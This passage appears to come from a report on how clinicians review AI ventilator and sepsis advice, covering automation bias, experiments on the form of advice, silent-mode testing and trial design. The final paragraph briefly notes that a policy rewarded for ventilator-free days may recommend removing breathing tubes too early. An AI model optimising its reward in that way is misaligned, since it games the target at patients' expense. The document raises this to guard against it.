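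The clinician must also be able to judge the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output gets harder to check. Much ventilator advice is hard to check, since even a doctor at the bedside can't tell which of two ordinary PEEP settings will get the patient off the ventilator sooner.

Physicians catch most gross errors when conditions are good. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six sepsis patients and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI. For two of the six, the researchers had made the advice unsafe,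 with extreme under- or overdoses. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion. Nobody rushed the physicians, and the researchers had planned about seven minutes per patient.

Finally, the clinician must be free to refuse. If the software requires a written reason for refusals but not for approvals, tired staff will approve. A manager's target for acceptance would have the same effect, and worry about who is liable when a refusal goes badly might too. In the simulated ward, a nurse following a script tried three times to persuade each physician to accept one unsafe recommendation. Only two physicians, both junior, gave in. That is reassuring, but the head of the department would put more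 pressure on a junior doctor than a scripted nurse does. Laws that require human oversight don't create any of these conditions by themselves.

### The arithmetic of combined accuracy

Suppose the software's advice is right 80% of the time and clinicians working alone are right 75% of the time. What they achieve together depends on how they treat right and wrong advice:

share of right decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × c

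Here p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice that clinicians accept, and c is the share of wrong advice that they replace with a right decision. If p is 0.80 and clinicians accept 95% of right advice and correct 30% of wrong advice, the share of right decisions is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82, which is higher than either the software or the clinicians achieve alone. If they accept only 85% of right advice and still correct 30% of wrong advice, the share falls to 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.74, slightly below what they achieve without the software.

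Right advice is four times as common as wrong advice in this example, so refusing 1% of the right advice cancels the gain from correcting 4% of the wrong advice. If the advice is right 95% of the time, refusing 1% of the right advice cancels the gain from correcting 19% of the wrong advice. More accurate software therefore leaves a reviewer fewer errors to correct and increases the harm from refusing a given share of right advice.

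Human review can also fail to improve on AI alone in diagnosis. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed humans, adding a human to check its work lowered performance. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a large language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

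Removing clinician review of ventilator recommendations on this evidence would be premature. The diagnostic studies could score each answer against a known diagnosis, but there is no agreed way to score a learned ventilator policy, and nobody has shown that one is right 80% of the time. The formula also treats every decision as right or wrong. A doctor who refuses a PEEP of 12 and chooses 11 may have done no harm, so some of the physicians' refusals in the simulated ward, where they stopped 29% of safe advice, may also have been harmless.

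Average accuracy can also rise while the advice harms some patients. Of 100 decisions in the example, the software is wrong about 20. Suppose clinicians alone would get 75 decisions right (12 of those 20 and 63 of the other 80), and with the advice they get 82 right (6 of the 20 and 76 of the 80). The advice has improved 13 decisions and spoiled 6. If the 13 are small corrections to FiO2 and the 6 are increases in PEEP for patients whose circulation is failing, the patients may be worse off overall.

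Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians accept recommendations, but a high acceptance rate doesn't show that a system is safe. In the example with 82% right decisions, clinicians accept 90 of 100 recommendations, 76 right and 14 wrong. Clinicians on another ward barely read the recommendations and accept 90% of them, whether right or wrong. They accept 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones, and even if they correct the other 2 wrong ones, only 74% of their decisions are right. Clinicians who accepted every recommendation would have a 100% acceptance rate and get 80% of decisions right.

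A change in the override rate may still be a useful warning once a system is in use. But to know whether review works, a hospital has to find out which recommendations were wrong and what clinicians would have done without them.

### One recommendation, several options or a warning

Sivaraman and colleagues measured both in 2025. Their software, which isn't a reinforcement-learning policy, finds the 100 situations in past records most similar to each sepsis patient's, groups them by which of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment the patients received, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate. Each combination has about eight patients on average, so one or two deaths can change the ranking.

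The researchers first tested the model's advice on the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen in training, using weighted importance sampling. The advice had an estimated return 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), on a scale where survival scored 15 and death scored −15. The researchers then looked separately at complex patients, defined in four ways. The advice scored 1.43 points below the clinicians for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely from one another, and 2.98 points below for patients with abnormal results in at least five of eight categories, such as kidney function and blood gases.

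Either deficit could be due to chance, but in both groups the advice did significantly worse relative to clinicians than it did in simpler cases. The drop was similar but less certain for patients with many plausible treatments. There was no such drop for patients with severe organ failure, so the difficulty seems to come more from conflicting signs than from severe illness. The average did not show that the advice was weak for the patients doctors most need help with.

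For the experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote up six complex cases from real records. Five experienced intensive-care physicians scored each of the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case from 1 to 7, without seeing the software's advice. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest score for that case. They randomly assigned each of the 228 participating physicians to one form of advice, and each physician chose treatments for four to six cases, one of them without advice.

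| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |

The advice in these cases was poor. Always following the single recommendation would have led to much worse decisions than having no advice, but the physicians who saw it did much better than the recommendation. Physicians who saw options to avoid made the fewest optimal decisions, although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect independent judgment.

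The evidence that the form of advice matters is stronger than the evidence that advice helps. Giving a single recommendation clearly beat listing options to avoid in the main analysis, but the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.049) in the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point scores. No form of advice was significantly better than none, so the gap between 56.3% and 47.1% is promising but could be due to chance.

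Physicians improved on bad advice by choosing treatments close to it, not simply by ignoring it. Those who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, while unaided physicians chose it 8.0% of the time, and the increase wasn't clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But poor advice also led more of them to choose a neighboring treatment, one step away in either fluid or vasopressor, and these neighboring treatments were optimal far more often than more distant choices.

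One case was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, a blood pressure of 71/53 and laboratory results still pending. Physicians who saw the single recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to choose a conditional plan, in which they would start a vasopressor only if fluid didn't work. The software could not have recommended this, because its 12 options included no conditional plans.

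A ventilator system should let doctors adjust a recommendation. A doctor who receives the recommendation "PEEP 12" may want to set 10, or to try 12 and return to 8 if blood pressure falls. If the screen offers only "accept" and "refuse", the doctor has to either accept a setting they would have changed or refuse advice that was partly useful. The log should also record adjustments separately, since counting them as acceptances or refusals would hide what happened.

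### Six written cases and a night shift

These physicians decided at most six cases each, so they had little time to get used to the software. A doctor who has seen a month of sensible recommendations may stop reading them closely. The advice in the experiment was also bad often enough to make an attentive physician suspicious. A system good enough for a hospital should be wrong less often, so its users may not be watching for its mistakes.

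The written cases presented the examination, scans and recent treatment in one place. A doctor on a night shift has to find them in several places while other patients need attention. The physicians also made only one decision per case and never saw the patient respond. On a ward, a doctor might notice a bad decision within minutes and reverse it, or be called away and not notice for hours.

The participants were also not typical of a night shift, when a junior doctor may confirm the recommendation. About 77% worked at university-affiliated hospitals, 92% had at least five years of intensive-care experience, and all had volunteered for a study of AI. The experts' scores are informed opinions about treatment and don't measure survival.

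The study also concerned drugs and fluids for sepsis. For ventilators, *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is a protocol for what its developers call a "Clinician Turing Test" of an AI ventilator assistant. The work of Sivaraman and colleagues suggests that a hospital should test the form of advice as carefully as its content. The hospital shouldn't assume that its own staff would catch bad recommendations as often.

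### What explanations add

Developers often propose explaining each recommendation to help reviewers. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues tested this with 86 intensive-care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 written sepsis cases. Depending on the case, they saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

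Compared with no extra information, the plain recommendation shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour and the explained one by 85, so the explanation had no visible effect on the size of the shift. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also didn't correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so a hospital couldn't use a staff survey about explanations to judge how much they influence decisions. The experiment had no measure of which doses were right, so we can't tell from it whether the shifts helped.

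In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from past records, with help from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The researchers chose moments when its advice differed from what most clinicians had done. Explanations led the clinicians to rate the software as more useful, but again didn't appear to change how often they agreed with it.

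The clinicians responded to the advice in four ways. Some ignored it in every case, some relied on at least part of it in every case, and others considered it and then accepted or rejected it as a whole. The fourth group "negotiated" by following one part, such as the fluid, and changing or delayed another, such as the vasopressor. The 2026 experiment measured negotiation and suggested that it can improve weak advice.

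Explanations do little to expose bad advice. In an experiment on choosing antidepressants, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), explanations did not protect clinicians from recommendations that experts had rated as poor choices. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 physicians in the simulated ward. When the AI's advice was unsafe, the physicians looked at its screen 37% more, but they did not look more at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, finds that the common kind of explanation for medical images, which highlights the regions that influenced the software, may even make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

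The screen should help the doctor check the measurements behind a ventilator recommendation. A message such as "Saturation 86%, weak pulse signal, last blood gas five hours ago" would send someone to the bedside, unlike a chart showing that saturation influenced the recommendation more than heart rate did.

### Automation bias

In the clearest experiments on automation bias, researchers plant errors and count how many go uncaught. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

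Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

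A case-specific warning may work better than a general course. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showed some of 72 trained physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

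The idea is harder to apply to ventilators. Several policies trained on the same hospital's records could all have learned to associate high PEEP with death, and their agreement on the same mistake would turn the light green. A warning based on something else, such as how few similar patients received the recommended setting, would be more independent.

Automation bias includes errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes these from errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice. Omission is a particular risk when a ventilator policy withholds recommendations because it is uncertain, since staff may read an empty screen as a sign that the patient is fine. The screen should show that the software can't advise on this patient,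 and why.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to judge

Reviewers must know what good treatment looks like to catch errors, and clinicians may lose some of that knowledge if software makes most of the decisions. If the share of wrong advice that clinicians correct in the invented example falls from 30% to 10% over a few years, the share of right decisions drops from 82% to 78%, which is lower than if they accepted every recommendation.

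Evidence so far on whether using AI erodes doctors' skills comes mostly from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers a Polish study in which the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI in other examinations. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

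Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterward. The before and after rates were about the same once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Experienced doctors' detection rate barely changed throughout. This is good news, but the uncertainty range for the inexperienced group still allows a fall to about 27%.

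Relying on software may erode doctors' skills more in ventilation than in colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, the doctor still examines the whole bowel and can look at each spot the software marks. But a doctor who only confirms PEEP recommendations no longer practices choosing PEEP, and rarely finds out whether a different choice would have been better. As a precaution, a hospital could hide the recommendation at random in a small share of low-risk decisions, as Sivaraman and colleagues did for one case per physician. Clinicians would keep practicing, and the hospital would learn how well they currently do without help.

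### Choosing a form of review

For routine changes, a single recommendation that the clinician can adjust is the best starting point. It is quick to read, and it did best in the 2026 experiment. But it can make a close call look clear-cut. In the 2023 study, researchers found that the AI Clinician often gave several treatments similar values.

A ranked list would show when the top options are rated almost equally, but the physicians who saw several options did no better than those with no advice, and some disliked contradictory options. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting the user open the alternatives, which would keep the screen simple for a doctor with 12 patients.

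A recommended range, such as "PEEP 10 to 14", also shows uncertainty and leaves the clinician some choice. Giving ranges for two settings at once is risky, because the upper ends of a PEEP range and a tidal volume range can be dangerous together. The software would have to recalculate one range as soon as the clinician chose a value in the other.

The screen could also present evidence without recommending anything. Nagendran and colleagues tested a simple version by showing doctors what their peers had prescribed. This shifted doses less than AI advice did, and the shift was not statistically significant. For a ventilator, the screen might show that clinicians set PEEP to 12 for 400 similar patients and to 20 for only one. Clinicians would then see that a recommendation of 20 had almost no support. But adding the death rate at each PEEP would be misleading, because sicker patients receive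 higher PEEP.

Asking clinicians to record their own choice before they see the advice protects their judgment more directly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The physicians stayed accurate even when the AI was wrong, but those who saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion deferred to it more. In the simulated ward, physicians stopped most of the unsafe advice, and all of them had committed to a dose before seeing it.

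*Painting the black box white* (2022) describes a procedure in which readers of electrocardiograms first give their own diagnosis, then see the AI's and may revise theirs, and then read the AI's explanation before giving a final answer. This lets researchers separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. If a hospital had clinicians record their intended ventilator settings before seeing each recommendation, it would know what they would have done alone, which can't be learned from the acceptance rate.

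Asking clinicians to record their own choice before they see the recommendation takes time, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it. Suppose 20 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, and this method raises the share of wrong advice that clinicians correct from 30% to 50% but lowers the share of right advice they accept from 95% to 90%. The share of right decisions stays at 82%, but wrong advice reaches the patient in 10 decisions per 100 instead of 14. That reduction is worth the effort if the errors it prevents are the dangerous ones. It probably isn't for small changes in FiO2, so a hospital could require a recorded choice only for changes above a set size. If the clinician's choice and the recommendation are nearly the same, no further review is needed.

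A second reviewer makes sense for recommendations far from usual care. Suppose a second clinician in the invented example checks all 90 accepted recommendations and, like the first, refuses 5% of the right ones and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. The share of right decisions rises only from 82% to 82.4%, and this takes twice the staff. Now suppose 10 of the 100 recommendations are large departures from usual care and 8 of those are wrong. If the second clinician checks only the large departures that the first accepted, there are 7 or 8 extra reviews instead of 90, and the share of right decisions rises to 83.6%.

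A second opinion works only if the second clinician judges independently. Seeing a colleague's approval may lead them to approve too, so the system should hide the first decision until they have entered their own. Hospitals also shouldn't rely on staff to request a second opinion. In the simulated ward, junior physicians requested one in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%, though both groups let some unsafe advice through. A fixed trigger for a second review would apply to everyone. It could be a PEEP change of more than 4 cmH2O or a setting that clinicians chose for fewer than 5% of similar patients.

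The trigger will also delay some good advice, because a policy can only improve on usual care by departing from it. The patient keeps her current settings while the second reviewer is on the way. With an oxygen saturation of 86%, she can't wait long, so the system needs a time limit, after which the clinician at the bedside decides without the software.

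## Testing on patients in silent mode and then in randomized trials

Researchers have to test a policy on live patients to learn whether it helps and how doctors will treat its advice after a month of night shifts. Old patient records can't settle the first question, and experiments with written cases can't settle the second. The safest way to start is silent mode, which hides the policy's output from the clinicians.

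### Advice that nobody sees

The main example is the IntelliLung study, whose protocol Theilen and colleagues published in September 2026. Four centers in Dresden, Sabadell, Madrid and Warsaw plan to enroll 530 adults likely to need invasive ventilation for more than 24 hours. Recruitment started in May 2025, and the investigators expect to finish at the end of 2027.

The software is a conservative Q-learning policy trained on 10,057 intensive-care stays from three public databases. It receives each patient's vital signs, ventilator readings, blood results and medication, and recommends ranges for PEEP, FiO2, respiratory rate and either tidal volume or the pressure of each breath. A server separate from the hospital's network stores the recommendations, and clinical staff cannot access it.

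Unlike the databases researchers train on, live data haven't been cleaned, and a blood result may arrive late or in the wrong unit. Theilen and colleagues warn that such differences, and types of patients who were rare in the training data, may change the recommendations unpredictably. Live data can also be more complete. For instance, driving pressure was only 61% available in one of the training databases, while a connected ventilator can supply the pressures continuously.

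A silent-mode study can show whether the software keeps working on a real ward and whether its advice is stable and plausible. A hospital could also use the log to count how many recommendations its doctors would have had to review each shift and how many the fixed bounds would have blocked. If the recommended PEEP jumps up and down every hour in a stable patient, the developers can fix that before it wastes doctors' time.

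However, silent mode can't test how the policy performs after clinicians follow its advice. If the policy recommends raising the invented patient's PEEP to 12 at 08:00 and her clinicians leave it at 8, the noon recommendation is for a patient with a PEEP of 8. If following the policy's advice causes a distribution shift, the shift therefore won't appear until a later stage.

The IntelliLung study also does not convert each recommended range into a specific ventilator setting. That conversion produced some very unfamiliar combinations of settings in the developers' earlier experiments.

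### What agreement measures

The primary endpoint is the share of time that the clinicians' setting is within the recommended range, calculated separately for each setting. Theilen and colleagues set no threshold for success, but they expect to estimate the median share to within about 2 percentage points for PEEP, 3 for respiratory rate and 7 for FiO2.

The invented patient shows why a high share of matching hours wouldn't demonstrate benefit. Her clinicians kept PEEP at 12 from 08:00 to noon, at 16 from noon to 16:00, by which time her blood pressure had fallen, and at 12 again until 20:00. A policy whose range always included 12 but never 16 would match them for 8 of the 12 hours, or 67%. If it instead repeated their mistake and recommended 16 from noon to 16:00, it would score 100%.

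The software also scores well on this measure for hours in which nobody had a decision to make, because settings often stay the same for long periods. On a ward where most patients have a PEEP between 5 and 8, a fixed recommendation of "5 to 8" for everyone would also score well. It would help to report the score of that fixed recommendation next to the software's.

Two secondary endpoints are more informative about decisions. The researchers will compare the direction of recommended changes with that of the clinicians' changes, and measure the time between the two. If the software regularly recommends a change two hours before clinicians make it, the software may have detected something early, or the clinicians may have been right to wait.

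Theilen and colleagues accept that agreement between the software and clinicians doesn't show that patients benefit. By "validation" they mean that the software produces stable, plausible recommendations from live data, and they leave its effect on patients to later trials. They use the clinicians' settings as a reference because these are concrete and patients actually received them, while guidelines often give no exact thresholds. They don't treat either as the right answer. They argue that full agreement may not be desirable, since cases where the software follows the guidelines and clinicians don't may show how care could improve.

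This is a fair reply, but it makes it hard for the study to count against the software, because high agreement would suggest that the advice is safe and low agreement might mean that it is better than current care. A hospital that runs its own silent test should write down in advance which results would end the project. For example, it could ask intensive-care doctors to judge a sample of disagreements without knowing which settings came from the software, and stop if they call more than a set share of the software's recommendations dangerous.

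The researchers will also count "missed opportunities", meaning times when tidal volume is above 8 ml/kg and PEEP is below 5 cmH2O. Both conditions must hold, so 11 ml/kg at a PEEP of 5 would not count. Finally, they will compare deaths and ventilator-free days between patients with high and low agreement. They call this analysis hypothesis-generating, which is right, because it has the same weakness as VentPilot's comparison.

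### The first doctors to see the advice

Between silent mode and a large trial, a few clinicians should use the system under close supervision. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers this stage. Researchers following it should describe the users and their training, how closely the users followed the system's advice, and any errors or malfunctions. It doesn't specify how many patients to include or which results are good enough to move on to a large trial.

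Clinicians can first judge the advice away from the patient. In the University of Pennsylvania's Clinician Turing Test, which *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* calls a "Phase 1b" design, they assess how safe and appropriate AI-generated and human treatment plans look. This costs little and puts no patient at risk. But it can only identify advice that looks wrong, and clinicians may mark down good advice because it looks unusual.

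The AI Clinician, the sepsis policy, was supposed to go through these steps. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run it in "shadow mode" in two NHS trusts, then show its recommendations to clinicians in a second stage. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an estimated enrollment of only 15. In the follow-up study, the investigators presented batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors, according to its registration, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*.

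For XP2, Imperial College London planned to put the software on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, including patients and senior doctors. Each doctor would say whether the suggested dose was appropriate, too high or too low, and whether they would change their prescription because of it. Doctors would also be asked whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically, which is a clever way to test readiness for a closed loop without the risk of running one.

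The study was meant to finish in June 2023 and prepare for a large randomized trial. But Imperial College London last updated the registry entry in February 2023, other listings still show XP2 as not yet recruiting, and no results seem to have been published. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published trial in which clinicians saw a reinforcement-learning policy's advice while treating real intensive-care patients.

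The original AI Clinician study compared old records with what the software would have recommended, so no prescriber had followed its suggestions. Imperial College London's 2018 announcement of the study, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, mentions hospital trials only as a plan. Some reviews give a different impression, such as *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, which describes lower mortality "when prescribers followed the AI Clinician's suggestions". Readers can check such a claim by looking in the original paper for when a clinician first saw a recommendation.

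### Vasopressin and insulin

The OVISS study of septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure, is also retrospective. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to recommend when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first drug for raising blood pressure. In records from hospitals outside the training data, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. When clinicians had acted as the policy recommended, the adjusted odds of dying in the hospital were 19% lower.

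That may be a real benefit, but an unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of matching the policy and the risk of the outcome by a bit more than 45% could explain the whole association. The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight. Kalimouttou and colleagues say bedside use needs randomized trials.

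Two trials are testing when to add vasopressin, without using a learned policy. The University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* compares a lower and a higher threshold for adding it. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot, with an estimated 300 patients, in which the electronic record assigns patients to early or standard treatment based on their norepinephrine dose. If early vasopressin works better, hospitals could adopt a fixed threshold, and a learned policy would then have to outperform that threshold to be worth using.

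The nearest case with real patients comes from a diabetes ward. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a system that recommends insulin doses and tested it in stages. First, an expert panel compared the system's doses with those of 15 physicians for 40 past patients. The system's doses differed from the panel's own by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. Endocrinologists then reviewed its recommendations at the bedside for 20 patients.

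Finally, physicians used the system to treat 16 inpatients for five days and adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

The trial had no control group, and the patients had been admitted to get their glucose under control, so they would probably have improved with ordinary treatment and hospital meals too. The absence of severe episodes in 16 patients is weak evidence of safety. If the true risk were 17% per patient, a trial of this size would still have no severe episodes about one time in 20. To rule out a risk above 1% with the same confidence, Wang and colleagues would have needed about 300 patients, none of whom had a severe episode.

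Insulin is also easier to test, because a blood glucose reading shows within hours whether a dose was too high. A ventilator team could follow the same order of steps, but it would learn almost nothing about survival from 16 patients.

### REALVENT and its four rules

A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to the advice or to usual care. For trials of AI, the SPIRIT-AI guideline lists what the protocol should contain, and CONSORT-AI lists what the report of the results should contain. Under both, researchers should state which version of the software they use, how it handles poor or missing data, and how its output feeds into decisions. The version matters because if researchers retrained the policy halfway through, the result would be an average over two different treatments.

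In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) reviewed ten randomized trials with about 100,000 patients and found that the reports often lacked details about training data, software versions and how clinicians interacted with the system.

REALVENT, a Chinese trial of ventilator advice, has the current design closest to what a learned policy would need. Su, Yang and colleagues published the protocol, *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback*, in July 2026. They plan to randomize 208 patients in nine intensive care units to either usual care or 72 hours of feedback from a cloud-based program.

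The "algorithm-driven" program in REALVENT's title is rule-based and was not trained on patient outcomes. Its main rules prompt staff to reassess the ventilator if tidal volume goes above 8 ml/kg, plateau pressure above 30 cmH2O, driving pressure above 15 cmH2O or mechanical power above 17 J/min. It also sends a summary every four hours and a report every day. Clinicians make all changes themselves and can override any suggestion. REALVENT can test whether ventilator advice changes care, but a success wouldn't mean that a policy like VentPilot works too.

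The primary outcome is the share of hours in which the patient meets all four limits. Su and colleagues expect the program to raise it from 47% to 67%. The 47% comes from an earlier study at one hospital that checked every limit except mechanical power, so the true starting point is probably lower.

Mechanical power is also the limit the invented patient would miss. At 08:00 her tidal volume, plateau pressure and driving pressure were within their limits, but her power was 17.6 J/min, so the hour would count as a failure. Raising PEEP to 12 was the right decision. It opened some of her lung and lowered her driving pressure, but by the usual formula it would also raise her power to 19.2 J/min, further from the target. Su and colleagues will also analyze each limit separately, which should show cases like hers.

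A bigger problem is that the alerts and the outcome use nearly the same thresholds, so the trial mainly measures whether staff follow the alerts. Patients may not benefit even if staff do. Munoz and colleagues found improvements in care processes in eight of their ten trials, but lower mortality in only two. Those two tested a sepsis predictor and an early-warning system, neither of which is a policy that chooses treatments.

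In REALVENT, the program logs when staff review each alert and what they change afterward. If the trial finds no effect, the investigators can check whether the advice failed or nobody read it. Any trial of a learned policy should keep the same records.

### Randomizing patients, units or periods

Su and colleagues randomize individual patients within each unit. This makes the two groups alike on average, but the same doctors and nurses treat both. A nurse who has spent a week reducing tidal volumes in response to alerts may start doing so for every patient. This is called *contamination*, and it makes the advice look less useful than it is.

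A trial can need many more patients if clinicians learn from the advice and apply it to the control group. Suppose the advice adds 1.5 ventilator-free days, and control patients get a third of that benefit. The difference between the groups then falls from 1.5 days to 1, and the trial needs 2.25 times as many patients to detect it.

Contamination is probably a greater threat to REALVENT than to a trial of a learned policy, because doctors can memorize four limits but not a rule that combines 26 variables. Doctors could still pick up a general habit, such as using smaller breaths, if the policy kept recommending it.

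Randomizing whole units prevents most contamination, since every patient in a unit gets the same kind of care. But patients in the same unit resemble one another, and each adds less information than a patient from somewhere new. The required number of patients rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per unit and ρ is the share of variation in outcomes due to differences between units. With 50 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, slightly less than the factor for contamination in the example above. A trial that needed 700 patients per group would then need about 1,390, or 28 units per group. With only three or four units per group, one unusually good unit could determine the result.

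Units can also switch between the two kinds of care in random order, as in VASSPR. Each unit then serves as its own comparison, so differences between hospitals matter less. This works well for a drug threshold, because staff can go back to the old one. If a unit uses the software's advice first, though, its later control period may still show the effect, because staff can't forget what they learned from it.

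Another option is to start every unit with usual care and introduce the software at random dates until all units have it, so no unit has to stop using it. However, more of the patients treated with the software then come from the later months, so the researchers must separate its effect from other changes over time. For example, ventilation has become gentler over the years, and researchers who ignored this trend would wrongly attribute it to the software.

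Researchers can also randomize doctors instead of patients. In one trial reported by Clinical Trials Arena, some physicians received AI feedback on whether their sepsis care met an American quality standard. Compliance was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without, but deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In intensive care, however, a patient on a ventilator may have several doctors in a day, and so could keep moving between the groups.

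For a learned ventilator policy, randomizing individual patients is a reasonable first choice because it needs few hospitals and the policy is hard for clinicians to memorize. In any design, clinicians should be prompted to review the ventilator for control patients as often as they receive recommendations for the other group. Otherwise, any benefit might come from a doctor visiting the bed every four hours rather than from the recommendations.

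### How many patients a trial needs

Most ventilator trials can't rely on deaths alone, because detecting a small change takes thousands of patients. Ventilator-free days are more sensitive. For two equal groups, the usual formula is

patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. SD, the standard deviation of ventilator-free days, is 10 here. The last column below shows how precisely the same trial would measure a difference in deaths if 30% of patients died in both groups.

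| Difference to detect (days) | Patients per group | Uncertainty about deaths (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | About 165 | ±10 |
| 1.5 | About 700 | ±5 |
| 0.5 | About 6,300 | ±1.6 |

The 3.1-day difference that VentPilot's developers found at the Mayo Clinic is only a retrospective association, as Nonalgorithmic points out, so it is a risky basis for choosing a trial's size. A trial planned around it, with 165 patients per group, would have only about a 27% chance of detecting a true benefit of 1.5 days. The investigators might then abandon a useful system. They also couldn't rule out that the system had raised the death rate by several percentage points.

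It is safer to plan for a difference of 1.5 days. A difference of that size would still be worthwhile, and ACTiVE, the large trial of a rule-based closed-loop ventilator, used the same figure.

The formula works best for averages of fairly regular data, and ventilator-free days are skewed. Patients who die usually count as zero, as do those still on the ventilator at day 28, while many of the rest have 15 days or more, so few patients are near the average. Researchers often compare ranks instead of averages, as Su and colleagues plan to do for this outcome. A trial team should check how many patients it needs by simulating realistic data, including the patients at zero.

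### Counting harm and deciding when to stop

Average ventilator-free days can also rise when more patients die. Suppose 30 of 100 patients die with usual care and the 70 survivors average 20 ventilator-free days. Counting each death as zero days, the average over all 100 is 14. With the software, 34 of 100 die, but the 66 survivors come off the ventilator sooner and average 22 days, so the overall average rises to 14.5. The results and every safety review should therefore report deaths separately.

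Trials should also count the specific harms that ventilator settings can cause. Su and colleagues will count severe lack of oxygen, dangerous acidity from carbon dioxide, air leaking from the lungs, unstable circulation after a change of settings, and unplanned rescue treatments. A trial of a learned policy could count these too, along with patients who need the breathing tube back within 48 hours of its removal, since a policy rewarded for ventilator-free days may recommend removing the tube too early.

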